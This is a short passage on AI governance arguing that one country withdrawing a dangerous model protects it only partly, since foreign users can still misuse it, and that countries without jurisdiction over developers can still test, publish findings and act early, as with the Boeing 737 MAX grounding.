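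A country that withdraws a model can still be harmed by its use abroad. If the EU ordered a hacking model withdrawn only in Europe, an attacker in another country could still use it against a European hospital. National withdrawal works better when the users themselves are at risk, for example from a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, or when the government has authority over the developer and can have the model switched off everywhere. For most leading closed models that government is the United States, so other countries depend heavily on its decisions. They can still test models themselves, publish what they find and act before the United States does, as several did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.
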